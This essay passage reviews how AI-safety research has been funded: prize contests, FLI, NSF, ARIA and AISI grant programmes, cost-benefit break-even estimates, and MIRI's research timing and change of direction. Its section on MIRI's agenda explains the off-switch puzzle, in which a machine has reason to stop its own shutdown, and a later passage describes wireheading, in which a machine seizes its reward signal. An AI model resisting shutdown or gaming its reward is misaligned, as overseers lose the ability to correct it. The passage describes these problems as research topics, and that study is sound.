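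Beckstead had spent years studying arguments in which an enormous payoff makes the probability almost irrelevant, but in his prize he treated the probability as decisive. The fund said that cutting the probability from 15% to 7% would significantly alter its thinking and affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. It offered no prize for a better estimate of how many people might live in the future. If 10^24 future lives had been the main reason for the grants, the cut would only have changed a trillion lives per $100 into roughly half a trillion, and there would have been little reason to pay $500,000 to learn that.

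Entrants included Katja Grace, whose *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* appears on the Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely anyone would receive the money.

Open Philanthropy (2023) revived the idea on a smaller scale with its AI Worldviews Contest, which it called the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition. It offered $225,000 for six essays, partly to encourage people to publish work they had started for the earlier prize. Entrants had to address the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

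One of the $50,000 first prizes went to *AGI and the EMH*, by the economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow. They argued that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either. At the time, long-term rates were low. The low rates are evidence about what investors believe, and they count against early AGI only if investors have thought about the question and can bet on it.

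Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave a larger award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It hadn't funded the tournament but had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

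Neither competition included a question on how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill use a risk of 0.1% and assume that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes. If the risk is instead the superforecasters' 0.38%, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.03 present lives, slightly more than $100 spent on bed nets. If $1 billion also averts only 0.1% of catastrophes, $100 saves 0.003 lives, about an eighth as many as bed nets.

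## Grant competitions and government programmes, 2015–2026

The Future Fund offered its prize for arguments about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In reviews of research proposals, by contrast, every applicant can point to the same catastrophe, so reviewers need some other way to rank them.

Four funders have published at least part of what they asked applicants for and how they chose among them. The Future of Life Institute is an American charity that works on large-scale risks from technology. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an American government agency that funds university research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency that funds ambitious, risky research. The AI Security Institute is a British government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

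| Programme | Money | Applications | Awards | Who chose | Dangers it cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute competition, 2015 | About $7 million | About 300 | 37 | A panel of experts | Extinction and ordinary harms |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | $20 million planned | — | 11 in the first round | NSF staff, with advice from outside reviewers | Failures in settings such as healthcare and transport |
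| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | £59 million | — | 10 to 16 expected from its first call | A programme director sets the direction | Risks from advanced AI, later mainly insecure software |
| AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, from 2025 | £27 million | Over 800 | 60 | Staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board | AI systems that people can't understand or control |

### Likelihood times importance

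Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million soon after its conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Musk acted after seeing how many AI researchers had signed the institute's open letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said. The signatories had agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was timely, but not that extinction was likely.

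The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), warns that creating human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Applicants didn't have to share this fear, and could propose work on legal liability for autonomous systems, privacy or the labour market. But the institute gave priority to research that would keep AI safe even if it became far more capable than it was then, and accepted work on near-term problems that looked like a first step towards this.

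The institute rated proposals by their expected positive impact per dollar and listed eight factors for reviewers to consider. One was "a high product of likelihood for success and importance if successful", with a note that risky research could qualify if the payoff was large enough. This product is the formula for expected value, so on this factor alone, a project with a one in a trillion chance of success would qualify if the applicant claimed it would save enough people.

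The other factors made that harder, because reviewers also had to consider scientific rigour, the team's qualifications, and whether the work was feasible within the grant period, which was at most three years. The institute advised applicants to state what they would produce and in which year. It didn't say how to weight the factors, so two reviewers could follow the guidance and still disagree about a brilliant proposal that was unlikely to succeed.

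The institute also wanted to fund work that would not otherwise happen. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from NSF, DARPA (the American military research agency) or a company. This was an attempt to raise the third of the three probabilities that determine a grant's worth, the chance that the grant makes the difference.

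About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). The first stage required only a short summary of why the project was topical and likely to have an impact, a rough budget and a CV. Reviewers invited about a quarter of the applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed these proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

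About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the 37 winners received about $7 million in total. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University won one for making AI systems explain their decisions, and Heather Roff won one for a study of human control over weapons. The range of projects could have appealed to donors who cared only about extinction as well as to those who had never thought about it.

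### What Open Philanthropy's extra million bought

Open Philanthropy, which had just made AI risk a priority, followed the competition closely. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei. They concluded there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. Musk had capped this round at $6 million. He also required the institute to spend it evenly over three years, which made it difficult to use the whole sum if any projects lasted only one or two.

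Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. It valued the extra research but also wanted the competition to go well, because this was the field's first formal call for proposals and talented academics might give up on AI safety if reviewers turned down good work. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which lines of research would matter, so it was pleased that the winners were taking many different approaches.

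It also thought the additional projects would have been very unlikely to win a grant in this competition without its money, but that some would probably have found another funder. It acknowledged that the research might prove useless to AI safety, and regarded this as a risk with any grant in so new a field.

Open Philanthropy had some complaints about the process. The institute was both its partner and a charity asking it for money, so it had an incentive to describe the proposals favourably. The institute gave it an estimate, based on a poll of the reviewers, of how many first-round proposals were high-quality, but Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong ones than this implied. The institute also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets had led some strong teams from leading institutions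 to withdraw, and that it helped to explain why the winning proposals included relatively little work on deep learning. This gap was unfortunate because the most capable AI systems now rely on deep learning.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes in unusual detail how a second funder can affect a grant competition. Amodei, who had joined the review panel, argued for 11 first-round proposals that seemed likely to be rejected without his support. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants. The other reviewers had therefore agreed to fund four projects that might not have passed the first round without him, which suggests that the short first-round summaries were a weak basis for rejecting proposals.

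About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy offered its money. Judging by their first annual reports, six of these seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure that they justified the time he had spent.

In the update, Open Philanthropy also said it had become more concerned that researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. A defender of Open Philanthropy made the same point against open calls in the later argument over MIRI's $3.75 million grant. A criterion such as "topical" doesn't prevent relabelling, because an applicant can satisfy it with a well-chosen introduction.

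By 2017 the winners had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. Funders can count papers and judge their quality, but nobody tried to estimate how much the $7 million had lowered the risk of extinction. It's hard to see what evidence they could have used after a year and a half.

### NSF's version of AI safety

The 2015 competition had some influence on public funding. An NSF official contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. In February 2023 NSF announced a programme entirely about safety, with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures as co-funders. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, a quarter of the programme's planned $20 million, and classed it as work on potential risks from advanced AI.

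In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF asked for ways to make systems that learn from data safe in uses such as healthcare, criminal justice, finance and self-driving vehicles. It wanted protection against rare events and "unknown unknowns", and evidence from experiments or mathematical proof. The dangers it listed included systems that competently pursue a goal nobody intended, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared. But NSF's case for the programme didn't depend on extinction or future generations.

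The agency was strict about what counted. It excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate at ordinary tasks, and it also excluded research on defending systems against attackers. Every proposal had to contain four sections:

- the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit the system under study
- a plain-language statement of what "safe" means for the whole system, and why it matters
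- the conditions under which the system would be safe, and a method for checking how far it is
- a plan for testing whether the method works

NSF would return a proposal without review if any of these was missing. Applicants for the larger grants, of up to $1.5 million over four years, also had to experiment on a real system, which would have been hard for anyone who wanted to study hypothetical machines far beyond any that exist. These rules make relabelling harder than the Future of Life Institute's did, but they also favour research that can show results on today's systems.

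Usually three to ten outside experts review an NSF proposal. They apply two standard criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society), and a proposal must meet both. NSF asks reviewers to consider what the applicants want to do, why, how, "how they will know if they succeed", and what benefits could follow. It also asks whether the ideas are creative or potentially transformative. A large possible benefit therefore counts in a proposal's favour, but it can't make up for having no way to tell whether the project has failed.

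One of NSF's review principles is relevant to Lewis's problem of whether to judge acts separately or together. The agency considers it unlikely that a small project's effect on society can be meaningfully measured in isolation, so it suggests assessing such effects across many projects, while still holding researchers accountable for doing what they proposed. This seems sensible, since a reviewer can check whether a team built and tested its method but not whether one $800,000 grant made society safer.

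NSF also limited its donors' influence. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but NSF ran the process and made the decisions. Employees of either funder couldn't take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. In 2015, by contrast, Open Philanthropy's adviser had sat on the panel and argued for particular applicants.

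The first awards were public by December 2023, when *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) described one of the two that involved a University of Pennsylvania laboratory. NSF gave a total of $10.9 million to 11 projects, many of which concerned robots, vehicles or power grids. A team at the University of Virginia planned to look for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then fix the software. A Harvard project on the safety of generative AI, which produces text or images, had "Near and Long Term" in its title.

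Whether this was a good use of Open Philanthropy's $5 million depends on how well methods for today's cars and power grids work on much more capable systems. If they work badly on those systems, Open Philanthropy gets much less of what it wanted, even though NSF still gets the safer cars it asked for.

### ARIA and the programme director

ARIA appoints a programme director to set the direction of a programme, rather than leaving it to a vote of experts. The director writes a thesis about what research could achieve, then looks for teams to carry it out. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", wrote the original thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes his plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. ARIA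 wanted numerical guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

The gatekeeper would need a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system would act, a precise statement of which outcomes were acceptable, and a proof that the system's actions would stay within those bounds. An electricity grid was one possible test case. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would also help build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

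In its first call, which was for the theory, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024), ARIA limited proposals to four pages and asked for diagrams, data or "strong rationale for why what you are proposing is plausibly critical". Applicants also had to list the known obstacles to success and say how the project differed from what they would work on if ARIA turned them down.

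To meet the "plausibly critical" standard, an applicant has to explain how the whole plan might depend on the proposed research, but doesn't have to show that the research will probably work, or that it will matter if it does. Someone relying on enormous stakes and an unspecified small chance could not give that explanation. The question about what the applicants would otherwise work on addresses the third probability again, since ARIA gains little by paying people for what they were going to do anyway.

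ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. It planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months each while they prepared full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a final deadline of 1 October 2025. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

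Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He was no less worried about AI, but he now expected the £18 million to make less difference.

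This is good reasoning about marginal impact, and a conventional review panel might not have managed it. Reviewers ranking proposals against published criteria can reject all of them, but it isn't usually their job to decide that the call has become pointless. The disadvantage is that the decision depended so heavily on a few people's reading of a trend. Outsiders could see the explanation afterwards but had no part in the decision, and the teams had already spent months on their plans.

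The programme's goals changed too. In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme would instead aim to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It put the £18 million into tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires. AI systems can write software much faster than people can check it, and Ammann hopes AI can help produce the proofs as well.

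According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish. It had hoped to show that companies could offer AI through restricted services with guarantees, as a safer alternative to general-purpose chat. Rapid progress had disproved its assumption that developers might keep the most dangerous systems from general release.

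ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will try to break what the winners build, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. ARIA may fund no one in a given round. Ammann is looking for uses that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The case for the programme is now based largely on benefits that people could notice within a few years, so a sceptic about AI catastrophe could support it.

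### The Alignment Project

The British government also funds research closer to MIRI's original concern. In July 2025, its AI Security Institute launched a fund of over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The institute's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, prioritised research on how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even when they are trying to do so, and on how to design systems that don't try. It invited both specialists and people new to the subject to apply.

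The AI Security Institute warns that without progress, future systems might operate in ways that people can't fully understand or control, "with profound implications for global safety and security". This warning is broad enough to cover both extinction and smaller disasters, so people concerned about either can support the research.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, then shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their budgets, plans and "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals.

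Applicants asked for a theory of change have to address the step that is easiest to skip in an expected-value argument. They may have good reasons to fear advanced AI and a good mathematical idea, but no explanation of how the idea would reach the people who build the systems. The staff's help may make these explanations more realistic but also harder to tell apart, because every shortlisted applicant learns what a good answer looks like.

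The first 60 grants went to about one in 13 applicants in February 2026. The winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics, and each project could receive up to £1 million. In its announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government said the fund had reached £27 million and promised a second round.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. If it would otherwise have spent that money on similar research, its contribution adds less than £5.6 million to safety work worldwide. But outside researchers may choose problems that OpenAI's own staff would not.

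### A case that counts only people alive now

None of these programmes had to put a number on future lives to choose between applicants, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on the subject. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that a democratic government could not base its policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive now for a slight reduction in existential risk, and most voters would not accept this. They also thought the argument unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, would support spending far more than governments do.

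The analysis depends on the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,200 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $12 million in recent years.

Shulman and Thornley considered a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They put its cost at no more than about $400 billion over ten years and thought it would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that time by at least a tenth of a percentage point. A simplified version of the sum, with round numbers for the American population and the value of a life, looks like this:

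- 330 million Americans × 0.1% = 330,000 expected lives saved
- 330,000 × $12 million = about $4 trillion in benefits
- $4 trillion ÷ $400 billion = about $10 of benefit for each dollar spent

The number of lives at stake is fixed at the population of one country, so a weak proposal cannot pass by assuming more future lives. The package would fail the test if it lowered the risk by less than about 1 in 10,000.

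The reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is the weakest part of the calculation. Officials can use records of earlier crashes to estimate the value of a crash barrier, but for AI they have only forecasts, which differ. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, or about 0.13% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. To reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the package would have to remove more than three-quarters of that ten-year risk. Using the experts' figure of 6%, it would have to remove about an eighth. The comparison is a little unfair to Shulman and Thornley, because existential catastrophes include some that leave survivors. The package also needs to remove only about 8% of the superforecasters' risk to break even.

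Another objection is that economists derive the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, so it may make no sense to apply it to the death of everyone. At $12 million each, 330 million Americans are worth about $4 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times what their economy produces in a year and more than they could ever pay. But the package would cost each American about $1,200 over a decade for a 1 in 1,000 reduction in the risk of death, which is similar to the choices economists use.

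Passing the test also doesn't make the package the best use of the money. The first few billion dollars might achieve most of the benefit, making the rest wasteful even though the total looks good. Some of the spending could increase the risk, for example by helping people build more capable AI. A cost-benefit analysis can include both problems, but only with estimates that nobody has.

Longtermists have the opposite complaint, that cost-benefit analysis leaves out future generations, who make up almost everyone they care about. Shulman and Thornley replied that in practice a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. They also allowed for some extra spending, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. Their reply is convincing if a few affordable measures can achieve most of the possible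 reduction in risk. If AI safety needed a large share of national income for decades, the two policies would differ greatly.

The same method gives a break-even point for the three government programmes. The next table uses the American figures above. For Britain, it uses a population of 69 million and a value of £2 million per life, close to the value British officials use for road safety. The table counts only the benefit of preventing extinction.

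| Spending | Reduction in the risk of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package, $400 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, £59 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Alignment Project, £27 million | 1 in 5 million |
| NSF's programme, $20 million | 1 in 200 million |

NSF's programme has the easiest target mainly because the United States has nearly five times as many people as Britain and puts a much higher value on each life. This is an odd basis for choosing between programmes, since extinction would kill the same 8 billion people whichever country paid for the research. A government that counts only its own citizens will also tend to spend too little on a danger that threatens everyone, because other countries get most of the benefit.

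A reduction of 1 in 200 million is far smaller than Lewis's cut-off of one in a million, though far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Even so, no reviewer could tell whether 11 university projects had achieved it. The case is easier to check if it includes the ordinary benefits that NSF and ARIA asked for. One use of ARIA's tools worth £100 million a year would repay the £59 million within eight months, even if the programme had no effect on the risk of extinction.

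## Proposals for research that may take decades

The Future of Life Institute's grants lasted at most three years and NSF's larger ones at most four, so applicants had to propose work they could finish soon. MIRI's mathematical research was harder to fit within these limits. In *Superintelligence Alignment*, slides he presented for MIRI, Critch estimated how long several AI safety agendas would take to have an impact. He estimated 15 years for the theoretical agenda, and described all the estimates as his own judgements. Research that takes this long can succeed too late to be useful, because somebody may build the dangerous systems first.

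### MIRI's case for starting early

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which Soares and Fallenstein (2017) later published as the chapter *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covers six topics. The papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 dealt with two of them, uncertainty about mathematics and how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself. Another is corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction even when it could prevent the correction.

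MIRI studied corrigibility through a puzzle about an off switch. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being shut down. It has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If its designers offer it 20 points for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Making the two outcomes equally valuable removes both motives. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a method of this kind, called utility indifference, but Soares and Fallenstein considered it only a partial solution. One gap is that a machine with no preference about the button has no reason to keep it working.

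Soares and Fallenstein wanted researchers to develop a general theory before anyone built a superintelligent machine. They thought engineers might reach superintelligence with methods that worked for reasons nobody quite understood, and that it would then probably be too late to align the system with human interests. They argued that even a theory too idealised to implement would help people judge whether a practical method was safe. They admitted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was a substantially larger risk.

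In *When AI Accelerates AI*, a post for its summer fundraiser, MIRI (2015) added that people might have less time than they thought. MIRI expected the arrival of human-level AI to coincide with unusually fast progress, for four reasons:

- AI that automates science and engineering can also automate AI research.
- If human-level AI is very difficult, it may need other inventions that speed up research generally.
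- Progress may come in jumps, especially if computers keep improving while researchers wait for an idea.
- Better AI attracts more investment, and perhaps a race.

Suppose AI looks 20 years away at the current pace, and a 15-year safety project starts today. If the pace triples after eight years, the remaining 12 years of progress take only four, and AI arrives in year 12, three years before the project ends. MIRI said that with a speed-up, AI might look distant until shortly before it arrived, so waiting for it to look close would be unwise. It also said that a speed-up didn't mean AI was near.

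MIRI's *Why Now Matters* also gave donors a more immediate reason to act. It argued that the field was just getting started and that a group that grew in 2015 could influence the field's methods more than one that waited until 2018. This is plausible, though most new charities could make a similar argument to donors.

### Which work to do first

Toby Ord gave a more balanced account in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. Ord considered five effects. Nearsightedness favours waiting, because people know less about a distant danger and may work on the wrong thing. The other four favour an early start for some kinds of work:

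- Course setting: it is easier to steer a small effort than a large one that is already under way.
- Self-improvement: a skill learned early is useful for longer.
- Growth: people who join a field early can recruit others.
- Serial depth: some work has to happen in sequence, so adding people later can't make up for lost years.

Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on the first three of these. Only serial depth supports starting a 15-year mathematical project immediately, and only if the project consists of steps that must be done one after another. The decade he was writing about ended in 2024, so by his reasoning the balance should since have moved towards direct work on the problem.

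Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, considered uncertainty about when AI will arrive in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). He argued that if AI arrives late, one extra safety researcher will add little because many more people will have worked on the problem by then. If it arrives soon, only the few people working today will have done so. Suppose the value of an extra researcher is proportional to the chance of a scenario divided by the number of people who will have prepared for it. A 10% chance of early arrival with 10 researchers then scores 0.01, while a 50% chance of late arrival with 1,000 researchers scores 0.0005. The extra researcher is therefore more valuable preparing for early arrival, even though it is five times less likely.

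This is a good argument for working now, but it counts against MIRI's kind of project. Someone who gives priority to scenarios where AI arrives early should prefer research that would be useful within a few years.

Scott Alexander's *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015) defended organisations like MIRI more directly. The thread *SSC Discussion* sets out his premises, starting with the claim that humanity will eventually build human-level AI if it doesn't destroy itself first. Alexander spent most of the post on whether people could do useful research in advance and whether they should start immediately. He thought some problems would affect almost any system that pursues goals. One is wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal and stops doing the job the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers can study that without knowing how anyone will build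 the machine. He also worried that AI might go from human-level to far more capable too quickly for people to wait until then to start the research.

Stuart Russell argued against waiting in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would call it too soon to worry. The comparison answers the claim that a danger decades away needs no attention, but astronomers would know the asteroid's size, path and date of impact. AI researchers in 2015 knew nothing equivalent about the danger they faced, so they had more reason than the astronomers to fear preparing for the wrong thing.

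### Preparing for the wrong machine

Karnofsky raised an early form of this objection when he compared friendly AI research to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Open Philanthropy's advisers later doubted that MIRI's agenda would help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI.

Defenders of early research can reply that some of its results don't depend on the machine's design. The off-switch puzzle is about what a machine prefers, so it arises for a neural network as much as for a program that proves theorems. But a solution may depend on the design. Utility indifference requires a programmer to adjust a machine's preferences, which is easy if they are written down as a list of points and much harder if nobody knows where in a large neural network to find them.

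A second reply is that early work trains people who can switch to the right problem later. This may be true, but a funder could get the same benefit by training them on current systems, unless they would learn something from the theory that they couldn't learn from those systems.

MIRI's prediction of the danger has held up better than its proposed remedy. Soares and Fallenstein worried about powerful systems that work for reasons their makers don't quite understand, which fairly describes the large neural networks that companies now sell. They proposed having a theory ready before such systems arrived, but MIRI itself says nobody has one.

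### What a ten-year head start is worth

Suppose a research programme needs 15 years. If it starts now, it finishes in year 15, and if it starts in 10 years, it finishes in year 25. The date on which AI arrives then decides whether the early start helps:

| AI arrives | Start now | Start in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 years | Too late | Too late |
| Between 15 and 25 years from now | In time | Too late |
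| After 25 years | In time | In time |

The head start matters only in the middle row. If that row has a 20% probability, and research finished in time has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, starting now adds at most 0.2 percentage points (20% × 1%) to the chance of preventing one, assuming unfinished research is useless. The gain is smaller if someone else would have started anyway, or if a later team could work faster because it could see what the systems looked like.

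Help from AI could remove the entire benefit of starting early. If AI tools available in 10 years cut the work from 15 years to five, researchers who start then would finish in year 15, at the same time as those who start now. MIRI had considered handing safety research to AI systems, but thought that without a special effort, people would be able to hand over the work of making AI more powerful before they could hand over safety research.

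Forecasts of when AI will arrive usually give a single middle date, with even odds on either side. The simplest way to get a probability for each row is to assume that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. The next table does this for one forecast from 2023 and three from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, with 2050 as the middle date if it did, so its row assumes a 40% chance by 2050. The Metaculus dates come from the forecasting site's list of AGI questions in July 2026. Its "weakly general" AI has to meet a lower standard and might not be dangerous, so the last row shows what would happen if a dangerous system arrived that early.

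| Forecast | Middle date | Within 15 years | 15 to 25 years | Gain from starting now, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 27% | 14% | 0.14 |
| MIRI's researchers, autumn 2023 | 9 years away | 69% | 17% | 0.17 |
| Metaculus, first general AI, 2026 | October 2032 | 82% | 12% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, 2026 | August 2028 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

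The second and third rows give almost the same date, autumn 2032. The gain fell from 0.17 to 0.12 points only because three years passed. Shortening the forecast to 2028 cuts the gain about thirtyfold. The experts' later date gives a smaller gain than MIRI's because it leaves a 59% chance that AI takes more than 25 years, in which case either start would be early enough.

Many people have reacted to shorter AGI forecasts by dropping slow projects. LintzA (2025) argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that these forecasts and other recent events had made many plans for governing AI obsolete, and probably some technical ones too. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AGI will arrive, and wants the field as a whole to spread its work across projects suited to several possible dates. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he said AGI could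 easily be more than a decade away. If he is right, it makes sense for some people to work on 15-year projects even if most shouldn't.

Timing alone doesn't make the case Pascalian. Suppose the programme costs $5 million a year, or $75 million in total, all counted as the cost of starting early. If the early start lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, it saves an expected 16 million of the 8 billion people now alive. That is about 213,000 per $1 million, compared with 200 for the health charity used earlier. Even in the table's last row, the programme saves about 4,000 per $1 million. These results depend on an invented figure, the 1% chance that the research prevents a catastrophe. With the original 20% window, the programme and the charity save the same number of people per dollar if that chance is about 1 in 107,000. A funder therefore needs forecasts to compare a slow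 project with a fast one, but it must also judge the research to know whether either is worth funding.

### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI made the theoretical agenda its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it began a second research push that involved more engineering. By December 2020 Soares had concluded that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It kept the theoretical team the same size.

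In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. It thought the alignment field, including MIRI itself, was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The release of ChatGPT and the public's response to warnings about extinction had made such an agreement seem more achievable, while GPT-4 had made some MIRI staff think there was even less time.

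The head-start calculation applies to MIRI's decision to begin in 2013. A 15-year programme begun then would finish in 2028, and one begun in 2023 would finish in 2038. If the Metaculus date of October 2032 is about right, and AI again has the same chance of arriving each year, there is roughly a 54% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2038. So MIRI had good reason to start when it did. It gave up mainly because it had made little progress on the problem, the factor that the invented 1% represents in the calculation.

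Yudkowsky and Soares went furthest, concluding that people shouldn't try to align a superintelligence at their current level of ability and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent. Others at MIRI were more hopeful. Lisa Thiergart dissented in the announcement itself. She thought research was still what MIRI did best, and that it should do more technical work that regulators could use, such as developing safety standards.

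A reader of the announcement thought MIRI had given up on theory too easily. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with the same assumptions, and thought more people should look for the right concepts from different starting points. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed in 1905 that they didn't need it. The example shows that slow progress doesn't prove a field is hopeless, but Einstein drew on ideas that Lorentz and Poincaré had already worked out. A new field may not have nearly correct ideas to build on, and no reviewer could have known in advance which physicist to fund.

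In 2024 MIRI described its new plan, policy work, as very unlikely to save humanity but better than any other plan it knew of. This is in tension with Yudkowsky's earlier advice to avoid long shots. MIRI gave no probability, so donors couldn't tell how unlikely it thought success was.

MIRI's finances made the change easier. In December, MIRI (2024) reported that it hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019, thanks partly to large gifts in 2020 and 2021. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. A group that must win a new grant every year has a strong incentive to describe a failing programme as promising, whereas MIRI was freer to say that its research had gone "far too slowly". But donors had less control over when the research stopped, and MIRI didn't know how many of those who had funded its mathematics would fund communication and policy work.

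### How reviewers treat unfamiliar research

People who propose long or unusual projects often complain that expert reviewers favour safe ones, and there is some experimental evidence for this. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for new ideas about diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Applicants and reviewers didn't know each other's names, and reviewers didn't know who the other reviewers were.

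Boudreau and colleagues found that slightly novel proposals received higher scores, but very novel ones received lower scores. They compared proposals statistically because they couldn't vary novelty while keeping everything else the same, and they couldn't rule out that very novel ideas have worse results on average. Even if they do, a hits-based funder might still back them for the few best results, which the study didn't track.

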